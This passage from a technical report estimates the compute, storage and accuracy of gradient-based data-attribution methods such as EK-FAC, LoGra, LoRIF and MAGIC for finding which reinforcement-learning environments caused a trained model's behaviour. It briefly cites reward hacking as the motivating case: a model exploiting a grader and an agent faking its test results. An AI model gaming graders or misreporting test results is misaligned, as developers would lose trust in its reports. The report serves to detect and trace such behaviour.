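These limits come partly from using only four GPUs. Full factors for the reference case would fill the memory of 45 to 79 80-gigabyte H100s. That is a lot for an academic group, but *DeepSeek-R1* and *MiniMax-M1* each describe training on 512 GPUs, so a developer able to train such a model should have enough. The software may be harder to obtain. Ruis and colleagues had to write their own because the public implementation they started from could not handle models above about 1 billion parameters.

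Liu and colleagues also compared the two versions of EK-FAC within dattri-LLM on one B200 GPU, using 64 queries and 512 sequences of 128 tokens.

| Model | Full factors | 64 × 64 factors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 17 seconds, 30 GB | 15 seconds, 8 GB |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 447 seconds, 96 GB | 50 seconds, 47 GB |
| OLMo-3, 7B | 3,444 seconds, 139 GB | 126 seconds, 40 GB |

The full version was 27 times slower on the largest model. This may be partly because it had room for only four queries at a time, compared with all 64 on GPT-2. The test also overstates the difference for a large job, because it spreads the one-off time for fitting the factors over only 512 short sequences. In the reference case, fitting full factors adds 6–9% to the compute for a full candidate pass. The full version was more accurate on the 7-billion-parameter model but not on GPT-2.

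Their results confirm that extra queries take little time when they fit in memory. On a 410-million-parameter model, full EK-FAC took 223 seconds for one query and 230 for sixteen. With small factors, it took 58 and 59 seconds. But this depends on the software. With Bergson, full EK-FAC took 278 seconds for one query and 461 for sixteen.

### The candidate pass in the reference case

A pass over all 5 million rollouts takes as much compute as the original updates. That is 50,000 GPU-hours, or $150,000, which is 43% of the cost of the training run. The larger case has 40 times as many tokens, so a pass would cost $6 million.

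The measured speeds of dattri-LLM support this estimate. At 110 billion parameters, it processed 5.6 sequences per second, or about 720 tokens per second per GPU. If speed falls in proportion to model size, a 300-billion-parameter model would process about 265 tokens per second per GPU, and the whole pass would take about 42,000 GPU-hours. It would probably take somewhat longer in practice, because 8,000-token rollouts need more attention computation per token than the 512-token sequences in the test.

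A developer with only one query can save about a third. A rollout's influence measures how its loss would change if the parameters moved slightly in the direction of the preconditioned query, so the developer can compute the loss before and after a small shift and take the difference. The two forward passes would take 33,000 GPU-hours and cost $100,000, and no backward pass is needed. Grosse and colleagues used the same idea to divide influence among the tokens of a sequence. Each further query needs another forward pass, so the saving disappears with the second query. The two losses are also so close that rounding in 16-bit arithmetic could hide the difference.

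The estimates so far use gradients from one checkpoint. The model changes during training, so a rollout's gradient at the end may differ from the one that updated the weights. Using ten checkpoints would cover more of the run, but full passes at all ten would cost $1.5 million, more than four times as much as the run itself.

Tracing a behaviour discovered after the pass costs another $150,000, unless the developer has saved compressed gradients. Grosse and colleagues found that loading gradients from disk takes longer than recomputing them, so saving them uncompressed doesn't help, even with unlimited storage.

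### Skipping groups with identical rewards

When all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, their advantages are zero. They therefore add nothing to the policy gradient, the part of the update that comes from rewards, and have no influence through it. The developer can identify these rollouts from the rewards already in the training log and leave them out of the pass without losing accuracy.

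The saving depends on how hard the tasks were. If the model succeeds with probability q and tries each task k times, the share of groups with identical rewards is

qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ

With 16 attempts per task, the chance that all of them succeed or all of them fail is 72% when the model succeeds 2% of the time and 44% when it succeeds 95% of the time. At a success rate of 50%, it is almost zero. If half the rollouts in the reference case belonged to groups with identical outcomes, the pass would take 25,000 GPU-hours and cost $75,000.

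Developers who already drop these groups before the update, as Microsoft AI did, would save nothing by skipping them. In other runs, the update may also include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, as DeepSeek's did, and that penalty has a gradient even when the advantages are zero. The developer can still skip the groups when tracing the effect of the rewards, but the results will not include the effect of the penalty.

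### Sampling rollouts from each environment

Researchers looking for individual training examples need to search as many as possible, but here the developer wants only a total for each environment and can estimate it from a sample.

If the developer randomly samples 2,000 of each environment's 100,000 rollouts, the sample contains 100,000 rollouts across all environments, and a pass over it takes 1,000 GPU-hours and costs $3,000. The developer then estimates each environment's total influence by multiplying the average influence of its sampled rollouts by 100,000.

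If s is the standard deviation of influence among an environment's rollouts and n is the number sampled, the standard error of the average is about

s / √n

For n = 2,000, the typical error is 0.022s. If the true average is a fifth of s, the estimate is typically off by about 11%, which is accurate enough to rank the environments most likely to have caused the behaviour. If the true average is a fiftieth of s, the typical error is larger than the average, and the estimate may even have the wrong sign.

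The formula is less reliable when a few rollouts account for most of the total, because a sample can miss them. Grosse and colleagues found such concentration in pre-training data, where the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12–52% of the total positive influence in their 22-billion-parameter model, depending on the query. For some queries in the 52-billion-parameter model, the distribution that best fitted the highest scores had an infinite standard deviation. With such a distribution, the error shrinks more slowly than the formula predicts as the sample grows.

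The next table shows how sample size affects cost and error. The last two columns give the chance that a sample contains none of the important rollouts if an environment has only 10 or 100 of them.

| Rollouts per environment | GPU-hours | Cost | Standard error | Misses all of 10 | Misses all of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | $300 | 0.071s | 98% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | $3,000 | 0.022s | 82% | 13% |
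| 20,000 | 10,000 | $30,000 | 0.006s | 11% | almost 0% |
| 100,000 (all) | 50,000 | $150,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column matches the earlier example of an exploit that the model finds once in 1,000 attempts. A sample of 2,000 rollouts would include, on average, two of the 100 that contain the exploit, which is too few to estimate their effect.

Skipping groups with identical rewards can solve this problem. Suppose the model tries each task in an environment 16 times and succeeds only when it finds the exploit. At most 100 groups contain a success, so at most 1,600 rollouts have nonzero advantages. The developer can process all of them with less compute than the planned sample would take, and with no sampling error.

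In an environment where the model also succeeds honestly, the developer can instead sample rollouts with probability proportional to the size of their advantage and correct for this when calculating the total. When one attempt in 16 succeeds, the success has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so this method would select the success about 15 times as often as any one failure. The technique is standard in statistics but untested for tracing environments.

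The developer should also spread the sample over many tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other and provide less information than attempts at different ones. However, taking only one attempt from each group increases s, because the positive advantages of successes and the negative advantages of failures no longer partly cancel within the group.

Once the candidate pass is sampled, the larger expense is fitting the factors, which costs $9,000 to $14,000. Ruis and colleagues used documents of only 512 tokens, so 6,400 rollouts of 8,000 tokens contain as much text as their entire sample. Fitting the factors on 6,400 rollouts would take 220 to 510 GPU-hours and bring the cost of the whole estimate, including the sampled pass, to about $4,000, compared with $70,000 for a single branch from 80% of the way through the run.

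## What does it cost to build, keep and query a store of projected gradients?

With a store of compressed gradients, a developer can trace behaviours discovered after the candidate pass without paying another $150,000 to repeat it. The gradients in the reference case would fill 3 million TB uncompressed, but current methods can reduce each one from 600 GB to a few MB or less. The store then takes up 1 to 12 TB and costs at most about $230 a month to keep, so nearly all the expense comes from filling it.

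### Projecting a gradient from both sides

Random projection replaces a long list of numbers with a short one whose entries are random weighted sums of the original numbers. If two lists go through the same projection, the inner product of the short versions is roughly proportional to that of the originals. Influence scores are inner products, so the developer can estimate them from the short versions.

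The simplest form of this method needs a random weight for every pair of original and projected numbers. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a projection to about 4,000 numbers, these weights would take 128 TB, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). The paper's method, LoGra, projects the inputs and outputs of each layer separately, which reduces the weights to about 1 GB.

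A small layer shows how this works. With four inputs and four outputs, its gradient has 16 entries. For a single token, each entry is the product of one input activation, which the forward pass computes, and one output gradient, which the backward pass computes. Suppose the activations are x = (1, 2, 0, −1) and the output gradients are δ = (2, 0, 1, 1). The developer draws two random lists for each side and reuses them for every token and every rollout:

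inputs: a₁ = (1, −1, 1, 1), a₂ = (1, 1, −1, 1)

outputs: b₁ = (1, 1, −1, 1), b₂ = (1, −1, 1, 1)

The inner products of x with a₁ and a₂ are −2 and 2, and those of δ with b₁ and b₂ are 2 and 4. Multiplying each number in the second pair by each number in the first gives the token's projected gradient, a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (−4, 4) and (−8, 8).

If the rollout has a second token with x = (1, 0, 1, 0) and δ = (0, 1, 1, 1), the same steps give the rows (2, 0) and (2, 0). The rollout's projected gradient is the sum of the two matrices, with rows (−2, 4) and (−6, 8). Computing the full 4 × 4 gradient and then projecting it would give the same result, but the GPU would have to hold the full gradient, which the steps above avoid.

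Four numbers are too few for accurate inner products. A layer 16,384 wide has 268 million weights, and projecting each side of its gradient to 64 dimensions leaves 4,096 numbers. These take up about 8 kilobytes in 16-bit precision, compared with 537 megabytes for the full gradient.

TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), uses the same two-sided projection. It combines the gradients of each group of four neighbouring layers before projecting them, and treats attention and MLP layers separately. The paper's model had 32 layers, so this gave 16 blocks of 64 × 64 numbers, or 65,536 numbers for each training passage.

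### Curvature in the projected space

The influence formula also needs a curvature matrix, which the developer can estimate from the stored gradients themselves. If M is a table with one row per rollout and one column per stored number, then

influence ≈ −qᵀ · (MᵀM + λI)⁻¹ · g

where q and g are the projected gradients of the query and the rollout. With D stored numbers per weight matrix, MᵀM has D² entries and takes up 4D² bytes in 32-bit precision. At D = 4,096 this is 67 megabytes, but at D = 262,144 it is 275 gigabytes for a single weight matrix.

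This growth limits how much detail LoGra can keep. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, put the practical limit at around 100,000 stored numbers per weight matrix. Their solution is to keep only the r directions in which the stored gradients are largest. If these directions are v₁ to vᵣ and the corresponding singular values of M are σ₁ to σᵣ, the influence is approximately

−(1/λ) · [q · g − Σⱼ σⱼ² / (σⱼ² + λ) · (vⱼ · q)(vⱼ · g)]

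This takes the plain inner product and removes most of the part along the directions of highest curvature. The developer stores D × r numbers instead of D². At D = 262,144 and r = 512, that is 0.5 gigabytes instead of 275.

In reinforcement learning, the developer should save each rollout's log-probability gradient and advantage separately, and multiply them only when calculating influence. If M contained gradients already multiplied by their advantages, rollouts with large advantages would dominate the curvature estimate, and rollouts with zero advantage would contribute nothing to it.

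### Rank-one and one-bit storage

LoRIF compresses each projected gradient further by storing two lists of numbers whose pairwise products approximate the entries of the matrix. For the 2 × 2 matrix above, the best such approximation captures 99.6% of the sum of the squared entries. This saves no space, because the two lists have four entries in total, the same as the matrix. But for a 64 × 64 matrix, they have 128 entries instead of 4,096.

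The approximation is much less accurate on real gradients. Li and colleagues found that on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a single pair of lists captured 39% of the squared size in attention layers and 31% in MLP layers. On the larger Apertus-70B, it captured 74% and 55%. They still recommend one pair, because in their tests a larger projection improved the results more than additional pairs did, and used less storage.

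Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, chose which directions to store instead of drawing them at random. They first fitted EK-FAC and kept the 262,144 directions with the highest curvature in each weight matrix. They then used gradients from 10,000 training conversations to find the combinations of these directions along which the gradients were largest, typically 2,048 per weight matrix. For each training example, they stored only the signs of the coordinates and one number for their average size.

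For example, the coordinates (3, −1, 2, −2) have signs (+, −, +, −) and an average size of 2, so the stored version stands for (2, −2, 2, −2). With the query (1, 0, 2, −1), the original coordinates give an inner product of 9 and the stored version gives 8.

The number of bytes per rollout, summed over all weight matrices, is

two-sided projection: Σ 2 · d₁ · d₂

rank-one storage: Σ 2 · (d₁ + d₂)

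one-bit storage: Σ (k/8 + 2)

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of projected inputs and outputs and k is the number of one-bit coordinates. The first two formulas assume 2 bytes per number.

On a 32-billion-parameter model, one-bit storage reduced the space needed for each example from 62.4 gigabytes to 115.6 kilobytes. For models from 1 to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues tested only how well the scores matched EK-FAC's rankings of 1,000 training examples. They compared the scores with retraining only on GPT-2, a much smaller model.

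### Sizes of existing stores

The table gives the sizes of several stores. f is the factor by which the projection shrank each side of a weight matrix. One GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes, and ≈ marks figures calculated from the other numbers.

| Method | Model | Training examples | Store | Per example | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | Llama-3-8B | 1 billion tokens | 3.5 TB | ≈1.8 MB | — | — |
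| TrackStar | 8B | 365 million | 87 TB | ≈262 KB | — | — |
| LoGra, f = 128 | OLMo-3-7B | 2.2 million | 1,639 GiB | ≈800 KB | 782 seconds | 0.55% |
| LoRIF, f = 128 | OLMo-3-7B | 2.2 million | 81 GiB | ≈39 KB | 36 seconds | 0.50% |
| LoRIF, f = 16 | OLMo-3-7B | 2.2 million | 647 GiB | ≈316 KB | 470 seconds | 0.99% |
| LoGra, f = 512 | Apertus-70B | 3.8 million | 1,815 GiB | ≈513 KB | 1,088 seconds | 0.18% |
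| LoRIF, f = 256 | Apertus-70B | 3.8 million | 334 GiB | ≈94 KB | 223 seconds | 0.26% |
| LoRIF, f = 64 | Apertus-70B | 3.8 million | 1,335 GiB | ≈377 KB | 844 seconds | 0.39% |

The tail-patch score measures how much the probability of the query's response rises after one more training step on the highest-ranked examples. Li and colleagues used different learning rates and numbers of examples for the two models, so scores are comparable only within the same model. On both models, LoRIF scored higher than LoGra with a smaller store, because it could use a larger projection. All of these stores cover pre-training or supervised fine-tuning data, not rollouts.

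Reading the store takes most of the query time:

reading time = number of rollouts × bytes per rollout / reading speed

In a test on GPT-2, Li and colleagues found that LoGra spent 96% of its 211 seconds loading gradients. Rank-one storage cut the total to 11 seconds, and the simplified curvature matrix cut it to 7. The Apertus tests, which used solid-state drives in a single server, processed the stores at about 1.7 gigabytes per second, including the time for calculations.

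Choe and colleagues estimated that comparing 256 queries with 1 billion tokens would take 11,300 A100 GPU-hours with EK-FAC. Their throughput figures imply less than two GPU-hours for LoGra once the store exists. The EK-FAC estimate is high because only four queries fitted in memory at a time in their test, so the training gradients would have to be computed 64 times. If all 256 queries fitted in memory, as they could if compressed using the method of Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC would need only one pass, taking about 180 GPU-hours. A store is therefore most useful when queries arrive at different times.

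### The store in the reference case

If each rollout took as much space as an example in the two largest Apertus stores, 5 million rollouts would fill 1.9 to 2.6 TB and cost $38 to $51 a month to store. However, the reference model is larger and would have bigger weight matrices.

The next table assumes a model with 70 layers, each with four attention matrices of 16,384 by 16,384 and three MLP matrices of 16,384 by 65,536. This makes 490 matrices and 300 billion parameters. The reading times assume a speed of 1.7 gigabytes per second.

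| Storage method | Per rollout | Store | Monthly cost | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 600 GB | 3 million TB | $60 million | 56 years |
| Two-sided projection, f = 512 | 2.3 MB | 11.5 TB | $229 | 1.9 hours |
| Rank-one, f = 64 | 824 KB | 4.1 TB | $82 | 40 minutes |
| Rank-one, f = 256 | 206 KB | 1.0 TB | $21 | 10 minutes |
| One-bit, 2,048 coordinates per matrix | 126 KB | 0.6 TB | $13 | 6 minutes |

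The one-bit figures leave out files that all rollouts share. The matrices that select the 2,048 coordinates took up 481 GB for the 32-billion-parameter model and would take up about 530 GB for the reference model. The method also needs the EK-FAC factors, which take up 3.6 to 6.3 TB. With both included, one-bit storage would cost $95 to $150 a month, more than either rank-one store. The shared files don't grow with the number of rollouts, so one-bit storage saves money only for a much larger collection.

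A rank-one store also needs its curvature directions, which take up about 0.15 TB with r = 512 and f = 64. Full curvature matrices would take up 63 TB.

Scoring 1,000 queries against the 4.1 TB store takes 40 minutes on one GPU and costs about $2. Computing the gradients of those queries takes another 10 GPU-hours if each is a single 8,000-token response, which brings the total to about $32. The monthly prices are for ordinary cloud storage, so the developer might have to copy the store to faster drives before running queries.

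Filling the store takes at least as much compute as the candidate pass. Li and colleagues processed the Apertus data in 180 to 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 360 to 400 GPU-hours. Scaling the higher figure by model size and number of tokens gives a lower bound of 35,000 GPU-hours for the reference case, because many of their examples may have been shorter than the 512-token limit. This is consistent with the estimate of 50,000.

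Building the largest Apertus store took 11% longer with LoRIF than with LoGra. The same increase would raise the cost of the pass from $150,000 to about $167,000. The increase should be smaller for 8,000-token rollouts, because compressing and saving a gradient takes the same work regardless of rollout length.

### Why storage limits work on pre-training data

Researchers who study pre-training often run out of storage first. Choe and colleagues limited their dataset to 1 billion tokens for this reason, and wrote that the same computing resources could handle more than 100 billion if they had a petabyte (1,000 TB) of storage. Chang and colleagues stopped at 65,536 numbers per passage because the index was already 87 TB, although results for their largest model were still improving as they stored more numbers per passage.

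A compressed gradient takes up the same space for a 400-token example as for an 8,000-token one, but computing it takes more work for longer examples and larger models. The passages in TrackStar's index averaged about 440 tokens, and its model had 8 billion parameters. Computing a gradient in the reference case therefore takes almost 700 times as much work as in TrackStar, while storing it in rank-one form takes up to about three times as much space.

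At reference prices, computing the gradients for TrackStar's 160 billion tokens would cost about $16,000, and storing them would cost about $1,900 a month. After nine months, the developer would have spent more on storing the gradients than on computing them. In the reference case, the 4.1 TB store would take more than 150 years to cost as much as computing its gradients.

Modern pre-training datasets are also much larger than TrackStar's. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Choe and colleagues. At TrackStar's average passage length, that is about 34 billion passages, and their gradients would take up 9,000 TB and cost $180,000 a month to store.

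With only 5 million rollouts, the developer can afford a larger projection. Lowering f from 64 to 16 would increase the store to 16.5 TB and the monthly cost to $330. On OLMo-3-7B, reducing f from 128 to 16 doubled the tail-patch score, but nobody has shown a similar gain for a model with 300 billion parameters.

### Longer rollouts, single tokens and multiple checkpoints

Li and colleagues truncated their examples to 1,024 tokens for OLMo and 512 for Apertus to save computing time. Truncating the reference rollouts to 1,024 tokens would cut the cost of the pass to about $19,000. But it would discard most of each rollout, possibly including the step where the model exploits the grader, because an agent may fake its test results only after thousands of tokens of ordinary work.

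If the developer keeps the full text, rank-one storage could lose more information on long rollouts than it did in the tests. One pair of lists can exactly describe the matrix that each token contributes, but the sum over 8,000 different tokens may need many more pairs. The developer can check this inexpensively by compressing a few hundred rollouts with one pair and with four, and comparing the influence scores.

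Saving a gradient for every token would avoid the problem and show which part of a rollout mattered. But even at f = 256, the 40 billion tokens in the reference case would take up 8,200 TB and cost $165,000 a month to store, more than the price of a candidate pass. It is much cheaper to find the 10,000 most influential rollouts first, then reprocess only those token by token, for about $300.

Stores for ten checkpoints at f = 64 would occupy 41 TB and cost $820 a month, but filling them would take ten passes and cost $1.5 million. The developer could instead compute each rollout's gradient only at the checkpoint nearest to the training step that used the rollout, which takes one pass in total. Each query then needs a gradient at every checkpoint, and each checkpoint needs its own curvature estimate, but these add little to the cost.

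### One gradient per environment

To find out which environment caused a behaviour, the developer doesn't need separate scores for 5 million rollouts. The influence formula is linear in the rollout's gradient, so the total for environment e is

influence of e = −∇f ᵀ · (G + λI)⁻¹ · Σ ∇ℓ(z)

where the sum covers all rollouts z from that environment. Suppose the preconditioned query is (1, −2) and two rollouts have gradients (3, 1) and (2, 2). Their inner products with the query are 1 and −2, which add up to −1. Adding the gradients first gives (5, 3), and its inner product with the query is also −1.

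The developer can therefore sum the full gradients from each environment and save only the sums. In 16-bit precision, 50 sums of 600 GB each take 30 TB per checkpoint and cost $600 a month to store. This costs more than a projected store, but it involves no random projection and gives the same environment totals as a full EK-FAC pass, apart from rounding. The developer should add the gradients in 32-bit precision, because small additions to a large 16-bit sum can be lost to rounding.

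This pass is also simpler to program. Training software already adds up the gradients of many examples before each update, so the developer can process one environment at a time and save the sum instead of changing the weights. EleutherAI's *Bergson Documentation* lists a command that combines a dataset into a single gradient and a setting for a column of rewards. The pass still processes every token, so it takes as much compute as any other candidate pass. Sampling the rollouts reduces the compute, but the sums still take up 30 TB.

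A sum doesn't show which rollouts were responsible, so the developer can't read those rollouts to see what went wrong. It also doesn't show whether the total comes from a broad pattern or a few extreme rollouts. If the developer later wants to split an environment by task type or grader version, or use different advantages, they have to run the pass again.

Summing scores over an environment also rules out scaling every gradient to the same length, a correction that worked well for TrackStar. Chang and colleagues scaled the gradients because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients otherwise ranked near the top. On their full set of web passages, this raised the tail-patch score from 0.04% to 1.95%. Scaling helps find individual examples, but the scaled scores no longer add up to the estimated effect of removing an environment. The improvement also suggests that unscaled scores, which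 environment totals depend on, can be very noisy.

The developer can avoid some of these losses at little cost. Dividing each environment's rollouts into ten random groups and saving a sum for each group gives a rough estimate of the error in the total. At full size, 500 sums would take 300 TB and cost $6,000 a month. Projecting them with f = 8 reduces this to 4.7 TB and $94. The same pass can also store individual rollouts for later inspection. A sample of 100,000 rollouts at f = 64 takes 0.08 TB and costs less than $2 a month.

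### Saving gradients during training

A developer who plans ahead can avoid the separate pass by computing and saving the projected gradients during each training update, which already produces the activations and output gradients that LoGra projects. In the reference case at f = 64, the projections add about 2% to the updates' arithmetic, or roughly 1,000 GPU-hours and $3,000. Saving the results and separating the rollouts within each batch would add some time. Choe and colleagues built LoGra as small extra layers that leave the model's outputs unchanged. EleutherAI's library can also collect gradients during training.

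These gradients come from the weights that each rollout updated, which suits reinforcement learning better than computing them all at the end. The developer still has to save checkpoints throughout the run, because a query gradient from the final model may not be comparable with a rollout gradient from much earlier. One-bit storage would be harder to use here, since it relies on EK-FAC factors fitted to a particular checkpoint. Random projections need no fitting, so the developer can choose them before training and use the same ones throughout.

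## How accurate is the answer that each method buys?

Gradient attribution is meant to predict what retraining would show, so researchers test it by retraining. On small models, stored gradients predict the retraining results weakly to moderately well. A more accurate method takes as much compute as several training runs for each query, and it has failed on long runs. There is less evidence from reinforcement learning, and it is less encouraging.

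### Scoring a method by retraining

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation introduced earlier. Researchers predict the result for each random subset of the data by adding up the influence scores of its examples, then compare the predicted order with the order after retraining:

LDS = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of subsets and d is the difference between a subset's predicted and actual rank. If a method ranks four subsets correctly except for swapping the middle two, the differences are 0, 1, −1 and 0, and the LDS is 0.8. A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than guesses.

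If predictions and results follow a bell curve, a method with an LDS of 0.4 puts two random subsets in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the estimated effects of 50 environments had a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects, the environment with the largest true effect would rank first only about 10% of the time, and in the top five about a third of the time. An environment whose effect was far larger than the rest would be easier to find.

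A low score isn't always the method's fault, because retraining is itself random. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, divide the error into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance between runs

Better attribution can reduce only the first part. To reduce the second, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on each of 100 subsets, each containing half the data, and averaged their results. These 500 training runs are feasible for a model with 124 million parameters, but they considered that many infeasible for their models with 7 billion and 70 billion.

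The table shows what similar tests would cost in the reference case.

| Test | What the developer runs | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDS | 500 runs on half the data | 29 million | $88 million |
| Leave-one-out replay | One replay of the logged rollouts without each of 50 environments | 2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Tail-patch | One training step on 48 rollouts | 0.5 | $1.50 per query |

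A developer who could run either of the first two tests would hardly need gradient attribution. The LDS test would leave each environment out of about half the subsets, so the developer could estimate its effect by comparing the runs with and without it. The replays would measure each environment's effect directly, if the remaining rollouts stayed the same.

The tail-patch test, which Li and colleagues used on their larger models, needs only one extra training step on the highest-ranked examples. On GPT-2, its scores rose roughly in line with LDS across the gradient methods. But the test shows whether more training on those examples would strengthen the behaviour now, not whether the model would have learned it without them. Rollouts that contain the behaviour could score well even if the model had already learned it elsewhere.

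### Accuracy against cost on GPT-2

Li and colleagues compared several methods on 233,000 training sequences and 487 queries, using one H200 GPU. The plain gradient comparison has no curvature correction. Representation similarity compares the model's internal activations on the query and on each training example. A dash means they did not report the preparation time.

| Method | LDS | Storage | Preparation | Time for 487 queries |
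|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 7 hours | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, largest store | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 6 hours | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, largest store | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 37 minutes | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar, largest store | 0.26 | 575 GiB | — | 241 seconds |
| LoGra, medium store | 0.21 | 144 GiB | 19 minutes | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium store | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 48 minutes | 26 seconds |
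| LoRIF, small store | 0.14 | 4 GiB | 18 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Plain gradient comparison | 0.06 | 575 GiB | — | 210 seconds |
| Representation similarity | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | — | 0.15 seconds |

For the first batch of queries, EK-FAC took 27 GPU-hours, or about $81 at the reference price, while LoGra took about 41 minutes and cost $2. EK-FAC was the most accurate method, but it beat LoGra by only 0.08.

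Much of the accuracy came from the curvature correction. LoGra's LDS was more than five times that of the plain comparison, although both used stores of the same size. A developer who leaves out the correction to simplify the calculation may therefore lose most of the accuracy.

Rank compression also reduced accuracy. Without it, a store with the same projection as the largest LoRIF store had an LDS of 0.39, about the same as EK-FAC's, but took up 2,298 GiB.

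It is unclear how large a store the reference case would need for similar accuracy. The largest LoRIF store shrank each side of a weight matrix by a factor of 4 and kept 32 pairs of lists per matrix. With the same settings, a store for the reference case would take up about 420 MB per rollout, or 2,100 TB in total, and cost $42,000 a month. But accuracy may depend more on how many dimensions remain than on the fraction kept. The 4.1 TB store shrinks a width of 16,384 by a factor of 64, which leaves 256 dimensions, more than the 192 that remain when GPT-2's width of 768 shrinks by a factor of 4.

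The highest and lowest scores can still be useful when the LDS is modest. For ten queries, Li and colleagues removed training examples, retrained the model and measured its perplexity (how poorly it predicts a text). Removing the 1% of examples that LoRIF ranked highest raised perplexity by 2.9 on average, while removing the lowest 1% reduced it by 0.7.

Testing the removal of single sequences took 2,550 training runs, even though the set held only 1,024 sequences. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra.

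### Following an example through the whole run

All the methods in the table except representation similarity use gradients from the finished model. MAGIC, developed by Ilyas and Engstrom, instead follows each example's effect through every later update.

For example, a model might have a single parameter that starts at 0. It trains on the number 2 and then on the number 4, and each update moves the parameter halfway to the current number. The parameter goes from 0 to 1, then to 2.5.

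MAGIC works backwards from the end. The second update moved the parameter by 1.5, so the second example contributed 1.5. The first update moved it by 1, but the second halved the effect of any earlier change, so the first example contributed 0.5. MAGIC therefore predicts a final value of 2 without the first example. Retraining gives the same result, because the parameter moves from 0 halfway to 4. Without either example, MAGIC predicts 0.5, but the parameter would stay at 0. MAGIC assumes that the examples' effects add, and this assumption becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

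For a language model, MAGIC starts with the gradient of the behaviour at the end of training and works backwards through the updates. At each update, it restores the model's earlier state, calculates how much each example in the batch contributed, and passes the gradient back to the previous update.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on an image classifier and 0.97 on a 2-billion-parameter language model trained with adapters. The best older method scored 0.25 on the classifier, and none beat chance on the language model. MAGIC was less accurate when they removed 20% of the data. Removing one of 50 environments removes 2% of the rollouts, but those rollouts resemble each other, so losing them could change the model more than losing a random 2%.

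These scores are also high because the test fixes the model's starting point and data order. MAGIC predicts how one particular run would have changed, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over several runs. A developer would have to apply MAGIC to several runs to learn whether an environment usually causes a behaviour.

MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model and must be rerun for each query. It treats the training data as fixed, so in reinforcement learning it would have to use the logged rollouts. In the reference case, three to five times the cost of the updates is $450,000 to $750,000 per query, whereas a candidate pass costs $150,000 and can serve many queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the effects of training data on many queries at once.

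*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs less computation but more disk space, because the number of checkpoints grows as the square root of the number of training steps. A 10,400-step run like R1-Zero's would need about 100 checkpoints, which would take up roughly 370 TB in the reference case.

MAGIC was also tested independently, using 400 retrained GPT-2 models. Its LDS was 0.98, compared with 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. SOURCE, an approximation that needs less compute, scored 0.39. It divides training into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each.

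### Where MAGIC stops working

MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning a small change in an example's weight causes a predictable change in the result. Many standard training methods are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that finding a smooth version can take work. Reinforcement learning could make this harder, because many of its algorithms ignore or limit updates beyond a fixed threshold.

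On long training runs, MAGIC's gradient can also grow too large to represent. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model on web text and arithmetic for 30,518 steps. As MAGIC worked backwards, its gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of about 10⁶⁰ over the whole run. The largest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 3 × 10³⁸, so 45% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the gradient's size fixed this, but the LDS was then only 0.17 to 0.22, close to chance in a test with 12 subsets.

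Attribution was much more accurate over short stretches of training. On a 152-million-parameter model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 for four periods of 100 steps each. In the reference case, 100 steps are about 1% of a 10,400-step run, so applying MAGIC to them would cost about $4,000 to $7,000 per query. Saved checkpoints can show when the behaviour appeared and so which steps to examine. The result would explain only what the model learned during those steps.

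Lee and colleagues also found that scores for individual pieces of text did not carry over to other runs. With a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between rankings was at most 0.09. Patterns across whole types of data were more consistent, which is encouraging for developers who want to compare environments.

However, adding up scores within each type of text would have hidden the most important type, worked arithmetic examples. These were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful pieces of text, but their average score was close to zero. When the researchers removed all of them, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of random data. A developer who saves only one summed gradient per environment could miss such an effect. With individual scores, the developer can check which environments appear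 most often among the highest and lowest scores.

### Replaying a short run at larger sizes

Liu and colleagues tested attribution on models with up to 7 billion parameters by training each one for only 16 updates on 512 sequences. They replayed each run 50 times, leaving out one random sequence each time, and measured how the loss on 64 test sequences changed. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual changes, and the time to process all 64 test sequences on one B200 GPU. A dash means that the method exceeded the memory or disk limit or was incompatible with the training software.

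| Method | GPT-2, 124M | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | OLMo-3, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845, 19 minutes | — | — |
| AdamW-influence, large sample | 0.762, 28 seconds | 0.639, 103 seconds | 0.633, 170 seconds |
| AdamW-influence, small sample | 0.680, 10 seconds | 0.526, 51 seconds | 0.437, 73 seconds |
| MAGIC | 0.833, 21 minutes | — | — |
| SOURCE | 0.773, 14 minutes | 0.275, 7.8 hours | — |
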